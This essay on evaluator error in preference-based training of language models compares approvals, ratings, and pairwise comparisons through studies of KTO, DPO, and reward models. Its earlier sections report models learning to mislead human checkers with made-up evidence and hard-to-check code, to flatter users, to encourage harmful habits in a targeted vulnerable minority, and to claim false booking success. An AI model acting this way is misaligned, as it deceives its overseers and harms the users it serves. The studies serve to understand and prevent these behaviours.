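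An error rate above one half doesn't always mean that J is negative. The strict evaluator from the worked example approves 40% of good outputs and 4% of bad ones. If 90% of outputs are good, this evaluator is wrong 54% of the time, yet J is 0.36. The error rate guarantees a negative J only if it exceeds both the share of good outputs and the share of bad ones.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

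Carelessness does not explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward.

The original and trained question-answering models both made up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's evidence was more believable. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original model's sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other.

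The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though the evaluator wrote those tests after training. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers look for first.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness as a control, correctness rose, and F rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

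### Whether ordinary training would have this effect

Chandna and colleagues examined the code behind the question-answering experiments and found that the setup made honest success nearly impossible. The training program cut each story to fit a limit of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but had almost no basis for scoring whether it was right.

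The reward barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones (a d′ near zero, in signal detection terms) but was better at separating persuasive answers from unpersuasive ones, so training could improve only persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story information again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems to depend on details of the setup, although it isn't clear whether the new model or the new prompts caused the change.

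The critique is strongest against the claim that standard training produces this effect. It does little to undermine the human results, because the evaluators had the stories and still approved more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the stories from the reward model was part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. But the 2024 paper does not mention this choice, and a reward model without the story is a much weaker judge than a person with three minutes to consult it.

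The corrected experiment doesn't show that persuasion disappears either, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The 28% of answers that were still wrong could have become more convincing. Even if people approved 64% of them, as in the table, 18% of all answers would be wrong but approved, compared with about 22% before training in the original experiment. Training that raises correctness this much can leave users better off even if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

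Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward or on programs. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward for programs came from real tests, so it contained information about correctness. The result for programs is therefore the stronger evidence that an incomplete check can teach a model to get past people who check in the same way.

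### Simulated users who could be won over

A model often has some information about its users, which sets them apart from hired evaluators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model trains on its users' reactions. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.) Language models played every user and supplied all the feedback.

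The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it held conversations with simulated users, whose feedback determined a score. The highest-scoring conversations became the thumbs-up examples and the lowest-scoring ones the thumbs-down examples. The team then updated the model with KTO, a method that learns from single approvals and rejections, and repeated the cycle. There were four settings:

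| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To play down the harm |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

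The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is implausible for therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while still answering the other 98% appropriately. The result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

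Average approval rates can hide a small group of users who approve harmful answers more often than sound ones. Suppose that most users approve 80% of sound answers and 5% of harmful ones, while the vulnerable 2% approve 40% of sound answers and 90% of harmful ones. Across all users, the approval rate is 79.2% for sound answers (H) and 6.7% for harmful ones (F), so J, the difference between them, is a high 0.725. Among the vulnerable users, J is −0.50. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving everyone sound answers, but a model that can tell them apart gets more by giving the vulnerable users harmful answers and everyone else sound ones.

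Standard tests did not reveal the problem, since scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often barely changed after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy, with limited success:

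- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting fell little, but benchmark scores improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

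The filter is also an evaluator with a threshold and a sensitivity, and it failed in different ways across settings. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice settings, it often failed to detect the harm. A stricter threshold might help with the borderline cases, but the filter needs better sensitivity to catch harm it can't currently detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

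These experiments show what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify them, but they can't show how many such users exist or how real people would react over time. Williams and colleagues call parts of the simulation unrealistic, especially the advice setting, where users who took the harmful option then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Hired evaluators should be harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its output.

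### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's accounts give a clear record of its decisions and a tentative explanation. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no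 specific test for sycophancy before release.

OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

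The explanation is less certain. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first, shorter statement, OpenAI directly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement includes a comparison with an otherwise identical update without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

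The proposed mechanism is plausible, because adding a reward can reverse the direction of training even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward is 0.10 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward is 0.20 higher for the flattering one. The honest answer's total reward is then 0.05 higher if user feedback has a weight of 0.25, but 0.05 lower if the weight is 0.75. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by 1.65 in the first case and divides them by 1.65 in the second.

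The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on a test of their approval. The testers' judgment was less precise but more independent of that approval.

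Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Meta's experiment with Love reactions was more controlled, since its three versions differed only in the weight given to predicted reactions. A moderate weight raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and the heaviest raised them by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and training too hard on the prediction produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave the reaction when ending a chat, so saying goodbye was an easy way to attract one.

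The farewells appeared even though the reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions. Han and colleagues had chosen Love reactions partly because they were associated with longer-term use. A ten-point increase in a new user's share of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Choosing a signal that correlates with long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, therefore does not guarantee that training will preserve the correlation.

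### How far one-bit feedback is to blame

A thumbs-up can't record that an answer was pleasant but wrong, though this limitation may not explain all these cases. Williams and colleagues consider imperfect feedback the root cause and expect other training methods to produce the same behaviour. In early experiments, a method that imitates only the best conversations gave similar results, though it learned more slowly and less reliably. This supports their view that KTO was not the cause, but it doesn't test the effect of the one-bit format, because both methods used the same simulated scores to select training conversations.

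Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. With their general reward model, which learned from pairwise comparisons, F still rose by 23.5 points on the answers that were wrong both times. It rose by 24.1 points with the reward model that judged single answers. Comparisons alone therefore did not prevent the problem. The similar rises don't prove that format is irrelevant, because the two reward models also differed in other ways and neither was given the story.

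Evaluators' ratings on a five-point confidence scale give mixed evidence on whether graded feedback would have helped. After training, evaluators gave full confidence to more of the wrong answers to questions, so a graded rating would have rewarded those answers too. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence. A yes-or-no verdict treats 75% the same as full confidence, whereas a graded rating would have preserved some of the evaluators' doubt.

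In the signal detection model, changing the feedback format has limited effect because a persuasive style improves the evaluator's impression of an answer, and comparisons and ratings also depend on that impression. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a plain, correct answer makes an average impression of 1. A wrong answer would average 0, but a persuasive style adds 1.5. At a threshold of 1, the evaluator approves the correct answer 50% of the time and the wrong one 69% of the time. A direct comparison removes the threshold, but the evaluator still prefers the wrong answer 64% of the time. A rating scale would also give the wrong answer the higher average.

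Approvals can limit the reward for persuasion, because the probability of approval levels off once an output seems well above the evaluator's threshold. More persuasion then adds almost no reward, whereas a reward model that learns from comparisons how much better one output seems than another keeps rewarding persuasion. Near the threshold, however, persuasion strongly raises the chance of approval, and approvals don't show whether persuasion or an equal improvement in quality caused the rise.

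Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the problem for rewards that come from pairwise comparisons. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, where each answer either agrees with the belief or does not. Let s be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, M₀ the same average over the others, and Z the average over all answers. The best policy under the drift penalty then changes the share of agreeing answers by

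s(1 − s)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Suppose that 30% of answers agree with the user's mistake, and that each earns 0.1 more reward than an answer that doesn't. At β = 0.1, training raises the share that agree to 54%. If 1% agree at the start, the same advantage raises the share to only 2.7%. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training is therefore much less affected by the same bias in its evaluators.

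The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose all corrective answers receive 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers receive 0.4 and the other 10% receive 0.9. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward, at 0.45. Under a strong drift penalty (β = 1), their share falls from 30% to 29%. Under a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it rises to 71%, because stronger optimisation concentrates on the few agreeing answers that receive 0.9. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only a lightly trained model, would miss this increase.

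Shapira and colleagues trace such rewards to the people who make the comparisons. If these people favour agreement strongly enough, the reward model learns to reward it. In their experiments across several models and datasets, such gaps in reward were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. This is the clearest evidence that comparisons are vulnerable as well.

One proposed remedy is the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. To apply it, a developer would need a judge that can recognise when a user's belief is false and whether an answer endorses it, regardless of how the original evaluators gave their feedback.

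## Training on single approvals instead of pairs

Since persuasive answers can win comparisons as well as approvals, comparisons need some other advantage to justify the extra work. An approval takes one output and one click, and users of a deployed chatbot supply approvals while using it. A comparison takes two outputs for the same prompt and someone to read both. The best evidence that developers can do without the second output comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose method KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains models on single approvals and rejections. They split each pair in existing datasets into one approved and one rejected output. Models trained on these separate outputs were usually as good as models trained on the intact pairs, and sometimes better.

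### How DPO learns from pairs

The usual method for pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model, because the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty can be turned around to give the reward that a policy implies:

reward = β × ln(π/π_ref) + constant.

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the output, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and the constant is the same for every output to a given prompt. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an evaluator prefers one output to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If r stands for ln(π/π_ref), the loss that training tries to reduce is

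−ln σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(other)]).

The constant cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between their r values, so it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to give the preferred output. At β = 0.1, if r falls from 0 to −5 for the preferred output and from 0 to −20 for the other, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) aims to correct this weakness.

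Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why single labels might replace pairs. Suppose that R = βr is the score of an ordinary classifier that predicts approval. Its loss is −ln σ(R) for an approved output and −ln σ(−R) for a rejected one. For any approved output with score R₁ and rejected output with score R₂,

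−ln σ(R₁ − R₂) < −ln σ(R₁) − ln σ(−R₂).

The DPO loss is never higher than the classifier's total loss, so a low classifier loss guarantees a low DPO loss. The guarantee holds only if the approved and rejected outputs answer the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely in feedback from real users.

### KTO step by step

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each labelled output, the calculation runs as follows:

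1. The implied reward is r = ln(π/π_ref). It is positive if training has made the output more likely.
2. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the outputs that the current model would give, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. (It has nothing to do with the function z used earlier.) Generating new outputs to measure it would be slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the output to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero.
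3. The value of an approved output is v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)), and the value of a rejected output is v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)). The weights λ_D and λ_U (for "desirable" and "undesirable") are both 1 by default.
4. The loss is λ_D − v for an approved output and λ_U − v for a rejected one, averaged over the data.

In this example, β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ = 3. Training has raised an approved output's log-probability from −52 to −50, so r = 2. The value is σ(−0.1) = 0.475 and the loss is 0.525. It has lowered a rejected output's log-probability from −40 to −47, so r = −7. The value is σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss is 0.269.

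The approved output is already 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, but its loss is still above one half because r is below z₀. If r and z₀ both rose by 10, the loss would stay the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model therefore has to learn what makes an output desirable, because raising probabilities indiscriminately also raises z₀.

Each update treats z₀ as fixed and pushes the output's log-probability up or down with a strength of

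λ × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))].

In the example, the push is 0.025 upwards for the approved output and 0.020 downwards for the rejected one. It is strongest when r equals z₀ and weakens as r moves away in either direction. An approved output with r 60 below z₀ receives a push of only 0.0002. In DPO, by contrast, if the preferred output's r is 60 below its partner's, the push is almost 0.1, the maximum. Under KTO, the model therefore learns little from examples that strongly contradict what it has already learned. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also means the model fails to learn difficult examples whose labels are right.

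KTO's link to psychology is loose. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, whereas KTO by default weights them equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, so KTO's results are evidence about a loss function more than about how evaluators think.

### The weights and the evaluator's threshold

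The evaluator's threshold, k, determines which outputs are approved. The learner has a separate level, z₀, which starts at zero and moves as the policy changes. z₀ affects how strongly a labelled output pushes the model, but never changes the label. The two are easy to confuse because both are levels that something has to exceed.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are more like payoffs. Suppose that an evaluator approves a certain output with probability a. Over many verdicts, the average push on it is proportional to a × λ_D − (1 − a) × λ_U, which is positive only if

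a > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U).

This formula also gives the confidence threshold that a penalty of λ_U/λ_D for wrong answers creates. With equal weights, training raises an output's probability if evaluators approve it more than half the time. With balanced weights, where λ_D times the number of approvals equals λ_U times the number of rejections, the cut-off is the overall approval rate. The table applies this to the three evaluators from the worked example, assuming half the outputs are bad.

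| Evaluator | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | Effect of equal weights | Cut-off with balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 4% | Lowers both | 22% |
| Neutral | 77% | 23% | Raises good, lowers bad | 50% |
| Lenient | 96% | 60% | Raises both | 78% |

Training with balanced weights makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely for all three evaluators. With equal weights, training on the strict evaluator's verdicts makes both less likely. The good outputs lose less probability than the bad ones, but some of the lost probability goes to outputs nobody has judged.

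The weights can thus offset a lopsided share of approvals, whether the imbalance comes from the base rate of faults or from the threshold, but they can't add information. For outputs equally far from z₀, the difference between the average push on good outputs and the average push on bad ones is proportional to (λ_D + λ_U) × J. If J is zero, that difference is zero for any choice of weights.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reached a similar rule by experiment. They recommend choosing weights so that the product of λ_D and the number of approved outputs is 1 to 1.5 times the product of λ_U and the number of rejected ones. With one approval for every ten rejections and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They suggest making the first product smaller than the second for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones.

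### What the 2024 experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO and DPO to train Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets of human preferences. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers were better than the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good responses. When models went through that stage first, KTO and DPO performed about equally at every size. When they skipped it, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

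In a further experiment, the researchers used either KTO or DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. The KTO model scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for the DPO model, and 52.6% against 44.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It did worse on multilingual question answering, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

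Human evaluators also preferred KTO. They chose the KTO model's answer over a reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's answer in 62.1%.

KTO and DPO differ in their loss functions as well as in the kind of label they use. When the researchers replaced KTO's value function with its logarithm, which is the shape DPO uses, the scores on mathematics and reasoning fell to 42.5% and 43.2%, close to DPO's. Most of KTO's advantage on those tests therefore seems to come from the shape of its loss. Single labels matched pairs, but there is little evidence that they were better.

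An even simpler method supports the same conclusion. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every preferred output a reward of +1 and every other output −1, then trained on this fixed data with a version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, where it was clearly worse.

"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO for feedback that is already binary, especially when approvals and rejections are very unequal in number. For pairs, it predicts that DPO will do better if the preferences are consistent and contain few errors, because KTO may then ignore examples it should learn from. It predicts that KTO will do better if evaluators often contradict one another. If 60% of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B, then at β = 0.1 DPO's best policy multiplies the starting odds of A to B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about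 58. A model that initially favoured B by 100 to 1 would therefore still give B more often after training. A KTO update with equal weights on approvals and rejections always moves the model towards A. This favours the majority's choice, but the paper acknowledges that it can disadvantage people with minority preferences.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies find that neither method is consistently better. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with the same code and data for each method. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8% over five runs, a difference well within chance. At 7 billion, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. Li used the same learning rate for both methods, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times as high, so the comparison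 may understate KTO's performance.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the ranking depended on the rest of the training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often an AI judge preferred its summaries to human ones. DPO was slightly ahead on Reddit posts (85% against 81%) but well behind on news articles (38% against 51%). When the supervised stage included both kinds of text, DPO led on both Reddit posts (88% against 61%) and news articles (69% against 55%).

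Other choices can matter more. In Li's tests at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of group-relative training beat DPO by nine points. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also reports that training on a model's fresh outputs generally outperforms training on a fixed dataset, but it closed the gap by modifying the losses of DPO, KTO and group-relative training. Practical advice for thumbs-up data has changed little, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends KTO when feedback is unpaired, noisy or dominated by one kind of verdict.

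### Labels made by splitting pairs

The main objection to these results is that most of the "approvals" came from comparisons. When a researcher splits a pair into one approved and one rejected output, "approved" means only "better than its partner". The partner serves as the threshold, so the threshold adjusts to each prompt's difficulty, and exactly half of the outputs for every prompt are approved. A person who clicks thumbs-up applies a standard that doesn't adjust this way.

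Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with qualities of 3 and 4, a hard prompt has two with qualities of −4 and −3, and the evaluator's impression of each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the evaluator approves both answers to the easy prompt and rejects both answers to the hard one more than 99% of the time. These verdicts show which prompt is hard but almost nothing about which answer is better. When comparing the two answers to either prompt, the evaluator picks the better one 76% of the time. Splitting a compared pair into two separately labelled answers keeps the information about which is better in the labels.

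Ethayarajh and colleagues, who call their splitting assumption naive, ran two experiments to test whether KTO depends on pairs. In the first, they trained Mistral-7B on a single output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all outputs and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are almost four points, so KTO kept up with DPO but was not clearly better. In the second, they discarded up to 90% of the approved outputs for a Llama model, kept all the rejected ones, and raised λ_D to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

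Both experiments show that KTO can train on an output without its partner, but the partner had already determined the output's label. Discarding approvals at random makes them scarce, as a strict evaluator does, but leaves the set of rejected outputs unchanged. A strict evaluator also rejects many good outputs, which made up 38% of its rejections in the worked example.

Jung and colleagues used data closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They counted an UltraFeedback helpfulness rating of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so the threshold was the same for every prompt. Approvals then came mostly from open-ended conversations, and rejections from tasks such as factual questions. They built three datasets, each from a different chatbot's answers. On two of them, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that KTO may need a stronger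 starting model when approvals and rejections come from different kinds of prompts.

In a more controlled experiment, Jung and colleagues took extra approvals from one group of tasks and extra rejections from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both an approval and a rejection. When that share was 25%, KTO made the model worse at the tasks that supplied the extra rejections. This would be expected if training penalised features of the task along with the faults in the answers.

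Their own method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), trains on the classifier loss with two corrections. It subtracts the midpoint between the average rewards of approved and rejected outputs, which plays a similar role to z₀. It also multiplies the loss for each rejected output by

(share of approvals with such a prompt)/(share of rejections with such a prompt),

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt. If writing prompts make up 80% of approvals and 20% of rejections, a rejected piece of writing has a weight of 4. If coding prompts make up the rest, a rejected program has a weight of 0.25. BCO improved the model on all three datasets. In an ablation on one of them, the plain classifier loss won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5's answers, and both corrections together raised this to 16.2%.

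The correction gives zero weight to any kind of prompt whose responses are never approved, so the model learns nothing from the prompts it handles worst. Jung and colleagues also used one learning rate for every method, which may again have disadvantaged KTO.

A program can be labelled by whether it passes its tests, without comparing it with another program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained one model on such labels with KTO and another with DPO on pairs of one passing and one failing program. The two models' scores differed by no more than 1.2 points on any of seven measures. This is good evidence that single labels can work when they come from an absolute standard. But a test suite applies the same standard to every program for a given task, while users who click thumbs-up differ in their thresholds and choose which answers to rate.

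### Ordinary classifiers as reward models

Developers who train a separate reward model usually train it on pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model used to pick the best output only has to rank outputs correctly, not predict how often evaluators prefer one to another. They therefore split the pairs and trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether each output had been the preferred one. As the reward, they used the classifier's score, which reflects an output's chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative.

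In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. Their advantage was largest when many labels were wrong, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were. The labels came from other reward models instead of human annotators, with simulated error rates of 5% to 38%. Sun and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 outputs. They didn't train a policy on its scores, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would work if a policy learned to exploit their mistakes.

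These labels also came from comparisons, but one experiment made the threshold depend less on the prompt. Sun and colleagues had simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts, so the answer used for comparison no longer reflected the difficulty of the other answer's prompt. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on comparisons within the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. A reward model can therefore learn a useful reward without a separate threshold for each prompt. However, the simulated annotators scored every answer on one common scale, and people may find it much harder to judge whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tax law.

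## Approvals, ratings and comparisons tested side by side

An evaluator who compares two outputs doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. In the signal detection model, the evaluator picks whichever output makes the stronger impression. For outputs of quality q_A and q_B, the difference between the impressions has an average of q_A − q_B and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, where σ is again the noise in one impression. The evaluator prefers A with probability

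P(A preferred) = Φ((q_A − q_B)/(√2 σ)).

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927. It has no threshold k, so a strict and a lenient evaluator with the same sensitivity make the same choices on average.

### One comparison against two verdicts

At d′ = 1.5, an evaluator picks a good output over a bad one with probability Φ(1.5/√2), or 85.6%, which is also the area under the ROC curve. As the threshold is lowered in tiny steps from the top of the scale, each step adds a thin vertical strip to that area. The strip's width is the share of bad outputs whose impressions fall within that step, and its height is H, the chance that a good output makes a stronger impression than they do. The strips therefore add up to the probability that the evaluator picks a random good output over a random bad one. The area equals this probability whatever the shapes of the two distributions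 of impressions, even when their widths differ.

A single verdict by the same evaluator is correct at most 77.3% of the time when half of the outputs are bad. But a comparison uses two impressions, so it is fairer to measure it against two verdicts. Suppose the evaluator judges a good and a bad output separately, and the developer picks the approved one, or chooses at random if the verdicts agree. The developer then picks the good output with probability (1 + J)/2, which is 77.3% with the neutral evaluator of the worked example and 68.1% with the strict or the lenient one, whose two verdicts agree 59% of the time.

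Comparisons help most when both outputs are on the same side of the threshold. Comparing two equally good outputs keeps 64% of the Fisher information that two exact impressions would give about the difference between them, however good the outputs are. Two approve-or-reject verdicts keep that much only if both outputs are exactly at the threshold, and they keep 13% if both are two noise units above it. But when the outputs differ greatly, the result of a comparison is predictable, so it gives little information. At a gap of four noise units, a comparison keeps only about 2%, while two verdicts with the threshold halfway between the outputs keep 13%.

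Comparisons also lose the absolute level of quality. Adding the same amount to every output's quality doesn't change the probability that one output is preferred to another, so a developer can't tell from comparisons whether a model's outputs are all excellent or all terrible. If 90% of outputs are bad, 81% of random pairs contain two bad outputs, and one of them still wins.

### When scores are noisier than comparisons

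In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out that people's comparisons may contain less noise than their scores if they can judge the difference between two items directly. If they instead compare items by scoring each, say from 0 to 100, and subtracting, comparisons should never be more informative than scores, because two scores already show which item is higher.

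They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to enter numbers or to pick the larger item in each pair. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons between consecutive items and counted how often the order was wrong, with a tie as half an error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, report the same tasks with some different figures:

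| Task | Comparing (2014) | Scoring (2014) | Comparing (2015) | Scoring (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
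| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their figures measure how often people disagreed. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks in the 2014 figures and in six of the seven in the 2015 figures. The size of the advantage is less certain, since for distances it shrank from 29 points to 3.

People also finished the comparison version sooner. The circles, for example, took 98 seconds instead of 181. But if each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison version required half as many answers, which would explain most of the time saved.

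A lower error rate does not settle the matter, because a comparison still provides only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format recovers the true values of d items from n judgments. With scores whose noise has a standard deviation of σ_c, the average squared error is

d × σ_c²/n.

When comparisons have noise σ_o, the error is proportional to d × σ_o²/n. The better format therefore depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ, but not on the number of items or judgments. The theorem bounds the constant of proportionality only loosely. If the true values extend one noise unit either side of their average, the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower bound.

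For items of nearly equal quality, the 64% figure gives a more useful estimate. If the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, their average squared error is about (π/4) × d × σ_o²/n. Comparisons are then more accurate than the same number of scores when the noise in a comparison (σ_o) is less than about 1.13 times the noise in a score (σ_c). If people compared items by subtracting two scores in their heads, σ_o would be 1.41 × σ_c, and scoring would be more accurate. Comparing is therefore better only if it avoids at least a fifth of the noise that subtraction would produce.

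The researchers also estimated the true values from the answers of five people at a time. For distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error (0.168, against 0.330 for scores). The advantage was smaller for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and there was none for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks. The result for distances is the most striking but also the least secure. The ranking from five people's scores had a correlation of only 0.085 with the truth, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 figure of 20% for one person's scores.

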